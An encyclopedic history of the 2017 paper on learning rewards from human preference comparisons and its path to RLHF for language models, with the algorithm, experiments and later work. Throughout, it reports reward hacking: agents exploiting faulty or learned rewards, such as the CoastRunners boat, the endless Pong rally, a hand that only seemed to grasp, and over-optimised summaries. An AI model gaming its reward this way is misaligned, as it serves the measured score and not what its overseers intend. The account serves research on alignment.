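# "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) and the origin of RLHF

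## The problem of writing down a goal, and what had been tried before 2017

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) is a machine-learning paper by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Tom Brown, Miljan Martic, Shane Legg and Dario Amodei, researchers at the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind. It describes how to train a computer-controlled agent without a written goal. A person watches pairs of one- to two-second video clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better clip in each pair, and the agent learns from those choices. In the paper's best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to backflip from about 900 such comparisons. Researchers later applied the method to language models, where it is called "reinforcement learning from human feedback", or RLHF.

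### Reward functions and how they go wrong

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the current screen of a video game or the joint angles of a robot, and picks an action using a rule called its policy. In "deep" reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network. After each action the agent also receives a number, the reward, which comes from a formula called the reward function. Training adjusts the policy to make the total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … as large as possible, where r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number slightly below one, so that earlier rewards count a little more than later ones.

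Training pushes the agent towards whatever the reward formula rates highly, whether or not the programmer intended it. This includes odd situations that the formula rates too highly. People usually call it reward hacking when an agent scores well on the reward but fails to do what people wanted.

Jack Clark and Amodei described a clear case in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI had trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, with the game's score as the reward. Most people would say the goal is to finish the race quickly, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect this. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed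 other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Clark and Amodei thought a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented this.

CoastRunners had a score, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write a reward function at all. Christiano and colleagues gave the example of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to define "the egg is scrambled" that way. With a simple approximation, the robot may earn a high reward without doing the intended task, as happened with the boat.

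One way around this is to show the agent what to do. In imitation learning, the agent copies a person's recorded actions. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers from the recording a reward function that would explain it, and the agent then trains on that function. Both methods need somebody who can perform the task, and hardly anyone could make a one-legged robot do a backflip by controlling its joints, even though anyone can see whether it has done one.

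Another option is to replace the reward function with a person who scores the agent as it goes, but this takes too much human time. The kind of agent that Christiano and colleagues wanted to train needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Just watching 1,000 hours, for a single training run, would occupy one full-time worker for about six months. The researchers thought the amount of feedback had to fall by several orders of magnitude before the approach became practical.

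### Learning from human judgement before 2017

A natural way to reduce the person's work is to train a program to predict their judgements and use its predictions in place of theirs most of the time. This idea was well established by 2017. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, presented a system called TAMER, in which a trainer watches the agent and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. The agent uses these signals to fit a function Ĥ(s, a), which estimates how strongly the trainer would approve of action a in situation s. It then takes the action with the highest estimate. Knox and Stone also argued that a person may be able to judge a task they can't demonstrate, either because the robot has more moving parts than a simple set of controls can handle or because the task, such as flying a helicopter, requires an expert.

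Human feedback quickly brought TAMER agents to a decent policy, but not to the best one. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris. By the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines per game, while none of the other learning methods in the comparison had got past five. After thousands of games, though, some of those methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines. The advantage was smaller when nineteen people trained agents on Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill.

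TAMER had other limits. The researchers picked numerical features of the situation in advance, and TAMER estimated the trainer's approval as a weighted sum of them. The Mountain Car agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for a key press to single out one action, so the algorithm had to spread each signal over the actions of the preceding fraction of a second. Knox and Stone also suspected, but had not tested, that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, which would mean that the same behaviour earns a lower score later in training.

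Comparisons suffer less from that last problem, because a person can say which of two attempts is better without keeping to a fixed scale. Research on learning from comparisons or rankings was called preference-based reinforcement learning. Much of the early work came from a group in Paris interested in robot swarms. A swarm's designer knows what the swarm as a whole should do, but can neither write a reward for each robot nor demonstrate what each should do. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) proposed a three-step loop: the robot demonstrates a policy, an expert ranks it against the best one so far, and the robot updates its model of the expert's preferences and looks for a better policy. They tested this on one robot in a maze and on two interacting robots.

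The same three researchers then added a rule for choosing which policy to show the expert next, so that each answer would be as useful as possible. With it, as Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) reported in *APRIL*, a couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy for Mountain Car and for a simulated cancer treatment. Their model of the expert was simple. It describes a demonstration by a list of numbers u, the fraction of time that the robot spent in each of a set of sensor-and-motor states, and gives it the value

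J(u) = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w_D u_D,

with the weights w fitted so that demonstrations the expert preferred come out higher. Such a model can learn no distinction that the states do not already draw. Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, cast the loop in more general terms: the computer presents two solutions, the expert prefers one, and the computer revises its estimate of the expert's utility function and searches for the next candidate.

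These experts had to judge whole demonstrations. In 2012 Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, asked for comparisons of short snippets instead, arguing that people find them easier to assess. Their method assumes that the expert has a target policy in mind and tends to prefer whichever snippet is closer to what that policy would have done. It then works out which target policies fit the answers. It succeeded on four small problems: swinging up a two-link robot, Mountain Car, balancing a pole on a cart and balancing a bicycle. The choice of questions sometimes mattered a lot. On Mountain Car, the method needed more than 500 random questions to match its results with 50 well-chosen ones. In all the experiments, a program that already knew the target policy played the expert, so they could not establish whether the method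 would work with human judgements.

Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm follows "the same basic approach" as the 2012 and 2014 work of Akrour's group, and that their way of questioning people closely follows Wilson's. Like TAMER, their method learns a model of what the human approves of, which they called a "reward predictor" and which is now usually called a reward model. But a TAMER agent maximises immediate approval and relies on the trainer to consider later consequences, whereas the 2017 agent maximises the sum of predicted rewards over time, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

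Moving from whole demonstrations to clips reduced the human time needed for each comparison. Christiano and colleagues estimated that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group had, for less than ten times the human time. They also dropped Wilson's requirement that both clips start from the same situation, which made the comparisons harder to interpret but removed the need to reset the simulator at will. They replaced the weighted sums with neural networks. Their description of the earlier work is a little unfair on this point. They wrote that Akrour's group relied on hand-coded features, but in the method that Akrour and colleagues described, a clustering algorithm builds the states from the robot's own sensor data, without knowledge of the task.

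"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" claimed scale as its new contribution, and did not claim to have invented learning from comparisons. Akrour's continuous problems had four degrees of freedom, while those in the 2017 paper had dozens. Its experiments also included agents trained on Atari games without hand-made features. The conclusion offers "the first evidence" that learning from human preferences could scale up economically to the reinforcement learning systems of the time.

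### Cheap human judgement as a safety problem

Christiano was interested in how much human feedback training requires before the project began. In 2015 he started writing about training AI on human evaluations, on a blog about "AI control", roughly the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. His early essay *Efficient feedback*, available on the website Arbital, uses the running example of a program that answers questions in ordinary language. Christiano argued that training the program to copy human answers has two drawbacks: every answer that differs from the human one counts as equally wrong, and the program must answer as a person would even where another way would be clearer or better. Rating the program's own answers avoids both problems, but the ratings are specific to that program, so it needs new ones as it changes.

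The essay's main remedy is to train an "evaluator" to predict the human ratings, alongside the system that learns from the evaluator. Christiano was unsure whether the evaluator should give scores or comparisons, but he saw one advantage in comparisons, because scores would need constant readjustment as the system improved. This is nearly an outline of the 2017 method. He wanted a remedy because several approaches to AI control involve a lot of human interaction, and the expense was already hindering experiments with them.

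The same concern appears in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016), a more widely read paper that Christiano also co-wrote. It sets out five research problems about accidents in machine learning, including reward hacking and "scalable oversight". It illustrates scalable oversight with a robot that cleans an office. The real objective might be how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result, but nobody can spend hours inspecting every training attempt. Training has to rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot can pass that check by hiding the mess.

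They proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning as a framework for the problem. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of steps or episodes, but the researchers still judge it on all of them. In the version they found most interesting, the agent can ask to see the reward where it would help most. The first technique they listed is to train a model to predict the reward and use its predictions when the true reward is missing. They suggested starting with simple control problems, with the reward visible on a random 10 percent of episodes, then moving to Atari games, and then to something like robot locomotion, with a human supplying the reward directly if learning proved efficient enough. The 2017 paper carries out much of this programme, but its agents never see a true reward value, only the outcome of comparisons.

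"Scalable oversight" has since acquired a second meaning, which is easily confused with the first. In *Concrete Problems*, human judgement is good but scarce. In the second sense, people cannot judge the work unaided, however many there are or however much time they have. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, derives the term from both the high cost of frequent human evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour, such as summaries of whole books or intricate computer code. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) uses only the second sense and defines scalable oversight as the supervision of models that know more, or can do more, than their supervisor.

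The 2017 paper addresses the first problem, the amount of human feedback needed. One of its stated aims is to handle tasks where people can "only recognize the desired behavior", which assumes that they can recognise it. Its main claim is that people gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions with its environment. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), acknowledged that the algorithm is only as good as the evaluator's intuition about what looks correct. In The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer*, Amodei's suggestions for next steps were again about using human feedback more efficiently, through semi-supervised learning or through richer feedback, such as language, so that a person could convey more in less time.

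### How the project began

Safety researchers at two competing laboratories collaborated on the work. Christiano and Amodei were at OpenAI, and Leike, Martic and Legg were at DeepMind, the London laboratory owned by Google. The paper lists no affiliation for Brown, but Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) placed him at OpenAI in DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback*. They presented the paper as the first result of a joint effort on technical AI safety, and described its central question as how people can tell a system what they want it to do and, as importantly, what they don't want it to do.

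Christiano has since explained why he took on the project. He believed that the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people evaluate a system's actions and train the system to act in ways they rate highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble because consequences are hard to evaluate, and he was already interested in more elaborate schemes in which AI systems would help the human judge. But most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017, and many who worked on alignment, thought that training on expensive human evaluations was impractical, so they had little interest in what might go wrong later. The elaborate schemes also depended on training from human evaluations, so somebody had to get the basic version working first.

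This recollection comes from years later, in a defence of the work against critics who thought it had done harm, so it deserves some caution. *Efficient feedback* does support the central point, since it already treats the cost of human input as what was holding research back.

When he started full-time at OpenAI in 2017, Christiano considered using only synthetic feedback, meaning comparisons made by a program that knows the true reward. That would have shown that an agent can learn from a practical number of comparisons, without recruiting people to make them. Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that going straight to human judges would be more convincing. It was also riskier. Leike recalled in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that he had thought it "reasonably likely" that the method would not really work. He compared it to generative adversarial networks, which also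 train two neural networks together and had taken many researchers several years to make stable.

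## The 2017 algorithm and its experiments

The 2017 method was hard because the reward function changed while the policy was learning, as Leike's comparison with generative adversarial networks suggests. The reward function stays fixed in ordinary reinforcement learning, but here a second neural network supplied the reward while still learning from human judgements of the agent's current behaviour.

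### Three processes running at once

The backflip is a convenient example. The robot, Hopper, exists only in a physics simulator called MuJoCo. Gandhi, Oates and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback*, later taught the same robot to backflip from a video. They describe it as two-dimensional, with eleven numbers for its state and three for its actions. At the start its policy is an untrained network, so it moves at random. Christiano and colleagues then ran three processes in parallel:

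1. The agent acts in the simulator, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to raise the total reward that the reward model predicts.
2. A program cuts pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each 1.5 seconds long for the robots, and shows them to a person. The person answers that the left clip is better, that the right one is, that it is a tie, or that they can't tell.
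3. The reward model trains on the answers so far, and the agent uses the updated model from then on.

These processes run at the same time. Early on, the person may be choosing between two falls, one of which happens to tip backwards. If they pick that one, the reward model gives tipping backwards a higher value, the agent does it more often, and later pairs look more like a flip. The person can then choose based on finer points, such as the landing.

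For the robots, a quarter of the comparisons came from the untrained policy, which for the backflip would be about 225 of the 900. The researchers then asked for comparisons steadily less often, reaching half the initial rate by two million frames. They wanted a decent reward model from the start but had to save some comparisons for situations the agent would reach only later. In the Atari experiments, the reward model used only the latest 3,000 answers, to give new ones enough weight.

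The researchers used the learning algorithms TRPO for the robots and A2C for the games because both cope well with a reward that keeps changing. They kept the usual settings except for TRPO's bonus for varied actions, which they adjusted because a policy that has stopped exploring adapts poorly when the reward changes.

The researchers also removed cues that could have revealed the goal without the comparisons. The simulator normally ends an attempt when the robot falls over, which signals that falling is bad. They replaced these endings with a penalty in the true reward, so the agent had to learn about falling from the comparisons. In the Atari games, they blacked out the score.

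### Turning choices into a reward

The person never gives a number, but the agent needs one at every step. The reward model therefore assigns a predicted reward to each step, and the algorithm adds these up over each clip. If the sums for two clips are S₁ and S₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

P = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 to estimate scores from pairwise choices. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

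Suppose the reward model's predicted rewards add up to 2.0 for one attempted backflip and 1.0 for another. The formula gives a probability of 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.731, that the person picks the first. Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless answers by assuming that the person chooses at random 10 percent of the time, which changes the probability to 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.708.

Training compares this prediction with the actual answer, using the cross-entropy loss:

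loss = −(μ₁ ln P₁ + μ₂ ln P₂).

Here P₁ and P₂ are the predicted probabilities for the two clips, and μ₁ and μ₂ record the answer: 1 and 0 if the person chose the first clip, 0 and 1 if they chose the second, and one half each for a tie. The algorithm discards "can't tell" answers. In the example, the loss is 0.35 if the person picks the first clip and 1.23 if they pick the second. Training changes the network's weights to reduce the total loss over all the comparisons, so an answer the model rated unlikely affects the weights more than one it rated likely.

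The 10 percent allowance limits that push. If the two sums differed by 10 and the person pressed the wrong key, the allowance would reduce the loss from about 10 to about 3.

The prediction depends only on the difference between the sums. When clips are the same length, adding the same amount to every step's reward does not change the probabilities, so the comparisons cannot determine the reward's zero point. The researchers therefore rescaled the predicted rewards to have an average of zero and a fixed standard deviation before passing them to the agent.

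The formula also assumes that a clip's value is the sum of separate values for its steps. This assumption works for a single backflip but not for every behavior a person might want. *Preference Transformer* (2023) describes a Hopper that learned double backflips from 300 human comparisons, using a reward model that takes earlier steps into account. An agent whose reward model scored each step without considering earlier ones failed to learn them, because the reward has to depend on how many rotations the robot has already made.

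### Choosing which clips to show

Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, and averaged their rescaled predictions to get the agent's reward. Disagreement between the models also gave a rough measure of uncertainty. The program drew ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as it needed, had each model predict which clip the person would prefer, and sent the person the pairs on which the predictions varied most. The person's answer should be informative if the models give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 for a preference for the left clip, but it probably adds little if all three give 0.9.

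The researchers called this "a crude approximation". Ideally they would have asked the question whose answer would most improve the agent, as Akrour's group had tried to do, but they left that to future work.

### Results on tasks with a known reward

The first experiments used standard tasks that already had a reward function, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to score it afterwards. This let them compare training on human comparisons, training on synthetic feedback, and ordinary training on the true reward.

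Most of the human judges were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm, but their instructions were fairly exact. For the ordinary Hopper task, in which the robot has to move to the right, they were supposed to prefer the clip in which its centre moved further right and to break near-ties by its height. For Atari, they first had to play the game themselves for five minutes. They took three to five seconds per comparison on average, and each experiment required 30 minutes to five hours of their time. These experiments therefore tested whether non-experts could communicate a goal that someone else had already put into words.

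On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched ordinary training, although their progress was less steady. Human comparisons were usually slightly less effective than synthetic ones, ranging from half as efficient to equally efficient. On Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, human feedback did clearly better. This was at least partly because the instructions told the contractors to put standing upright first, which helped the robot learn.

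On seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, the results were mixed:

- In BeamRider and Pong, synthetic feedback matched or came close to ordinary training with as few as 3,300 comparisons.
- In Seaquest it got near that level eventually, but more slowly.
- In Space Invaders and Breakout it never caught up, though the agents improved a good deal.
- In Qbert synthetic feedback also came near in the end, but with human feedback the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing to judge.
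- In Enduro, a driving game, human feedback beat the ordinary version of the same algorithm. An agent acting at random seldom overtakes another car, so it seldom earns any reward to learn from. The human judges tended to reward any progress towards overtaking.

On most games, human comparisons worked about as well as the same number of synthetic ones, or slightly worse. Often they did about as well as 40 percent fewer synthetic comparisons. The researchers suggested that contractors may have lowered the results by making mistakes, disagreeing with others working on the same run, and answering at an uneven pace. In DeepMind's announcement, Leike and colleagues described the failures more bluntly than in the paper, writing that the system did not work at all in "a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout."

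All the human results deserve some caution because each human-feedback curve shows a single training run. The curves for synthetic feedback and ordinary reinforcement learning average five runs for the robots and three for Atari. On two of the eight robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, one of the paper's authors gave the feedback because time was short.

Single runs can be misleading in this kind of work. Matthew Rahtz spent eight months independently reproducing OpenAI and DeepMind's method, as he recounts in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*. He got one agent to play Pong from synthetic comparisons and another to keep level with the other cars in Enduro from human comparisons. Near the end, he re-ran his simplest test, moving a dot to the middle of a square, with settings he had thought were fine, and they worked in only one run out of three.

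A later study also suggests that "nearly matched" does not hold for every robot task. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) rebuilt the 2017 method with a newer learning algorithm and tested it on three other simulated robots, running each experiment ten times. Even with 2,100 synthetic comparisons, the rebuilt method performed worse than the same algorithm trained on the true reward.

In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari run cost about $25 in computing and about $36 in human labour, based on 5,000 comparisons over five hours at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the human feedback much further would bring diminishing returns because the two costs were already comparable. Their conclusion held for games that a contractor could learn in five minutes.

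### A surprising result, and what the reviewers made of it

On the robot tasks, agents trained on 1,400 synthetic comparisons did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. This is odd because the program that generated the comparisons used only the true reward, and each comparison showed only which of two clips had the higher reward.

The result bothered one of the three anonymous reviewers of Christiano and colleagues' paper for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference where it appeared in December 2017. Reviewer 3 thought synthetic comparisons should do strictly worse than the true reward, was not satisfied by the explanation that the learned reward was smoother, and asked for a more rigorous analysis. Reviewer 3 also found the contribution "rather incremental", and Reviewer 2 called it a trivial extension of earlier methods. Reviewer 1 was much more positive, recommending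 acceptance and predicting that the paper would get a lot of attention.

The criticism that the work was incremental is fair for the basic idea. But the extension does not seem trivial, because Rahtz had so much trouble getting it to work even with the finished paper to work from.

Christiano and colleagues suggested that the surprising result arose because the learned reward was "better shaped". A shaped reward gives credit for steps towards the goal as well as for reaching it, which makes learning easier. Their reward model tends to give positive values to any behaviour that is usually followed by high reward. In the conference version, they added two less interesting possibilities: small changes in the relative scale of the rewards, or their use of the bonus for varied actions. They did not run an experiment to separate these explanations. Rahtz saw a hint of shaping in Pong, where his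 reward model seemed to give a small positive reward whenever the agent hit the ball, even though the game rewards only points.

Reviewer 1 made the related suggestion that human judges may respond less to the reward inside a clip than to how promising the situation looks, in which case their answers would produce a shaped reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later developed a version of this idea in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023). They imagine a task in which the agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. Two two-step clips each score −2, but the agent moves toward the goal in one and away from it in the other. The 2017 formula makes the two equally likely to be preferred, while most people would prefer the first.

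Knox and colleagues assume instead that people judge by regret, meaning how far each action falls short of the best one available. Under that assumption, the 2017 method learns an approximation of the "optimal advantage", A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s). V* is the total reward the agent can expect from situation s if it acts as well as possible, and Q* is the total it can expect if it first takes action a and then acts as well as possible. The best action scores zero and worse actions score below zero. With the exact advantage as its reward, an agent would still learn the right behaviour, and more easily, because the reward at each step already shows which action is best. Errors in a learned approximation can prevent this.

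This may well explain why the method works with people despite its crude model of them, but it cannot explain the result that troubled Reviewer 3, because the synthetic judge compared summed rewards, as the formula assumes.

### The backflip

The experiments on known tasks tested the method, which was meant to teach behaviour for which no reward function existed. The backflip was the main demonstration of this. Hopper learned to flip backwards, land upright and repeat, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of human time. Meanwhile, according to OpenAI, the agent accumulated about 70 hours of experience in a simulation that ran much faster than real time.

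The paper's authors, not the contractors, judged the backflip. DeepMind's announcement blurs this by mentioning backflips in a sentence about feedback from "a non-expert". The authors also judged two other new behaviours. A two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. An Enduro agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to drive level with other cars instead of passing them, although changes in the background confused it. The evidence that these behaviours succeeded is in videos, with no success rates.

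Christiano and colleagues wrote that it was "unclear how to hand-engineer a reward function" for such behaviours. But a footnote to OpenAI's own announcement contains one for the backflip:

reward = backroll × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × effort + 0.05 × backslide).

Backroll is the speed of backward rotation, effort measures how hard the joints are working, and backslide is the speed of backward travel. So the formula mostly rewards spinning backwards, and rewards it more when the robot is high up. The formula took two hours to write and produced a backflip, though OpenAI judged it "a lot less elegant" than the one learned from human feedback. Comparisons were therefore quicker than writing a reward, and probably gave a better-looking flip, but they weren't necessary to teach the robot to do one.

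Both approaches have since come to require much less human effort. Lee and colleagues taught Hopper a backflip with 50 human comparisons, partly by letting the agent explore on its own first so that the earliest clips were worth judging. In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had the language model GPT-4 write the reward function from a description of the task. The researchers judged from video that Hopper then landed the backflip in all 100 test runs.

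The 70-hour figure also helps with a discrepancy over how little feedback the method needs. The preprint's abstract and the conference paper give a figure of less than 1 percent, but the abstract on the NeurIPS website gives about 0.1 percent. The backflip's 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips come to 45 minutes of footage, or about 1 percent of 70 hours. For Atari, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips are roughly half a percent of the 50 million steps in a run. The 1 percent figure therefore looks closer to the truth.

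### Which parts of the method mattered

The researchers also tested the algorithm with parts removed one at a time, using synthetic feedback throughout. On the robot tasks, comparing single frames instead of clips gave much worse results, and matching the original results this way would have taken many more comparisons. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame. People needed some time to understand what was happening in even a short clip, so the researchers chose roughly the shortest length at which this fixed time no longer made up most of the comparison time.

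The researchers asked people to compare clips rather than score them because people's comparisons were more consistent. To test whether comparisons were also better for training the reward model, they trained it on each clip's exact total reward instead. This worked much worse on the robot tasks, probably because the rewards vary so much in size that they are hard to predict. On Atari, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither form of feedback was consistently better.

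Choosing the clips on which the three models disagreed most was disappointing, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random. Rahtz found random choice more reliable in early tests and used it throughout. He wondered whether choosing by disagreement led to too many questions about strange behaviour and too few about common situations. Lee and colleagues found that choosing by disagreement helped with a four-legged robot, their hardest walking task, but gave no extra benefit on two simpler ones.

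The most serious failure came when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the beginning and none afterwards. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that had learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it kept the same rally going indefinitely. Leike and colleagues explained that once feedback stops, the agent keeps reaching situations that nobody has judged. If the reward model overestimates the value of those situations, the agent learns to seek them out. This is reward hacking, as with the boat in CoastRunners, except that the faulty reward is learned.

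Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent trains. This feedback helps in Pong because anyone watching an endless rally can see that the agent is not scoring. It is less effective when bad behaviour looks good on video, as it did when a simulated robot hand only appeared to grasp an object.

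## From simulated robots to chatbots, and from "human preferences" to "RLHF"

Christiano planned to apply the method to language next. In mid-2017 he and Alec Radford, another OpenAI researcher, built a prototype on an LSTM, a type of neural network that transformers have since largely replaced for text. By Christiano's account, it did not look promising enough to scale up. He had hoped to finish a language-model version in the first half of 2018, a schedule he later called about two and a half times too optimistic. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017 and also thought language was the most important area to study, started a larger team in 2018, which finished its first project in 2019.

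### Demonstrations before comparisons

An Atari agent that starts by acting at random may never do anything worth preferring, so choices between clips of its play carry little information. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind and OpenAI addressed this weakness by first training each agent to copy an expert player's recorded games. They then trained it against a reward model learned from choices between clips.

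They tried this on nine games, mostly with synthetic feedback and up to 6,800 comparisons per run. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which require a lot of exploration, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress. Across the games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. The combined method beat pure imitation in at least seven games and outplayed humans in Pong and Enduro.

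Ibarz and colleagues also took reward models from successful runs, froze them, and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed. They saw persistent reward hacking only when the feedback had stopped, which agrees with the 2017 result in Pong.

Their results were less encouraging about the helpful "shaping" that human judges seemed to provide in 2017. Contractors tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This created "reward pits", in which the agent kept repeating useless behaviour. Human feedback did clearly worse than synthetic feedback in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

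### From clips to written answers

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token of a text, usually a word or part of a word. Irving's team started with GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. Such a model is already a policy, with the text so far as the observation and the next token as the action. Unlike Hopper, which began with random movements, GPT-2 wrote fairly fluent English before anyone gave it feedback.

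In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had people compare whole pieces of writing instead of video clips. Judges read a prompt and four possible continuations, and picked the best. Offering four at once let judges compare more continuations for each prompt they read. The reward model, which also started as a copy of the language model, gave each prompt x and continuation y a single score, r(x, y). For two continuations, the 2017 formula still gives the probability that a person prefers the first, but it uses these scores instead of the summed step rewards.

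This removes the assumption that rewards add up step by step, which had made double backflips hard to learn. Both candidates again start from the same situation, as they did in Wilson's method, because a program only has to supply the same prompt twice.

### The penalty for drifting

Ziegler and colleagues also added a penalty, adapted from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues, that keeps the model near its starting point. Training maximises

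R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)].

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, ρ(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The log ratio, averaged over the answers of the model in training, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

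Suppose the starting model writes a certain summary once in a million attempts, and the new model writes it once in a thousand. The ratio is 1,000, and its natural logarithm is 6.9. With β = 0.1, the value the researchers used for news summaries, the penalty is 0.69. They had scaled the reward model so that its scores for the starting model's answers had a standard deviation of one. The summary therefore has to score about 0.7 standard deviations higher to make up for the penalty.

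When the researchers left out the penalty and trained a model to maximise the score of a program that rates how positive a text is, the model produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The program rated this gibberish highly, but the starting model would almost never write it, so the penalty would greatly lower its total score.

The penalty keeps the language model's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. This guards against the 2017 failure in Pong, where the agent exploited the reward model's errors once the comparisons had stopped. The penalty also discourages the language model from settling on a single answer, much as the bonus for varied actions did for the robots.

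But the penalty does not help if the reward is wrong. A bug once reversed the reward while training still kept the model close to natural language. The judges had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote only fluent, sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only after it had finished.

### What the judges were really rewarding

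The method needed little feedback to learn a style. After 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 86 percent of the time.

Summaries were harder. With 60,000 comparisons, the models became what Ziegler and colleagues called "smart copiers", copying whole sentences 71 percent of the time from Reddit posts and 98 percent of the time from news articles. Judges preferred the results to human-written summaries in 96 percent of the Reddit cases and 84 percent of the news cases, but they liked the source's first three sentences slightly more. Their instructions were to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are easy to check for accuracy. The researchers concluded that the judges were not measuring the kind of quality the model was meant to learn.

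When feedback was collected continuously, a careless judge's answers could reach the reward model before anyone noticed. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues instead collected comparisons in large batches. They also trained the judges, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their work. The judges then agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other.

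The new dataset had nearly 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to human-written ones 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43 percent. Part of the advantage came from writing longer summaries, but controlling for length lowered the preference for the feedback models by only about five percentage points. The researchers could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations, so the result does not show that an hour spent comparing summaries improves a model more than an hour spent writing them. The comparisons took thousands of hours of human work, far more than the backflip had required.

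Stiennon and colleagues also tested how far they could trust the reward model. They trained models with weaker and weaker penalties and asked people to judge the summaries. More optimisation improved the summaries at first. Then quality fell while the predicted reward kept rising, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences. The penalty therefore works only if β is large enough, and finding a good value requires further human judgements.

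### InstructGPT, Anthropic's assistant and ChatGPT

Summarising is one narrow task. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to almost anything that OpenAI's customers asked for. They started with GPT-3, whose largest version has 175 billion parameters, and trained it in three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This set had about 13,000 prompts.
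2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yields between 6 and 36 comparisons, from which a reward model learned.
3. Reinforcement learning trained the model against that reward model, with the penalty, on 31,000 further prompts that needed no human answers.

The result, InstructGPT, is best known for the finding that people preferred its 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. This finding does not isolate the effect of learning from comparisons, because InstructGPT had also learned from written examples. A better test compares InstructGPT with a 175-billion-parameter model whose training stopped after the written examples. Judges preferred InstructGPT about 73 percent of the time, so learning from comparisons helped considerably.

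InstructGPT also invented information less often than GPT-3 in tasks where it should have relied on a supplied text (21 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent). It got worse on some standard language tests, but the researchers largely fixed this by mixing ordinary next-token training into the third step. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the model had mostly learned the preferences of their contractors and of the researchers who instructed them, not "human values" in general.

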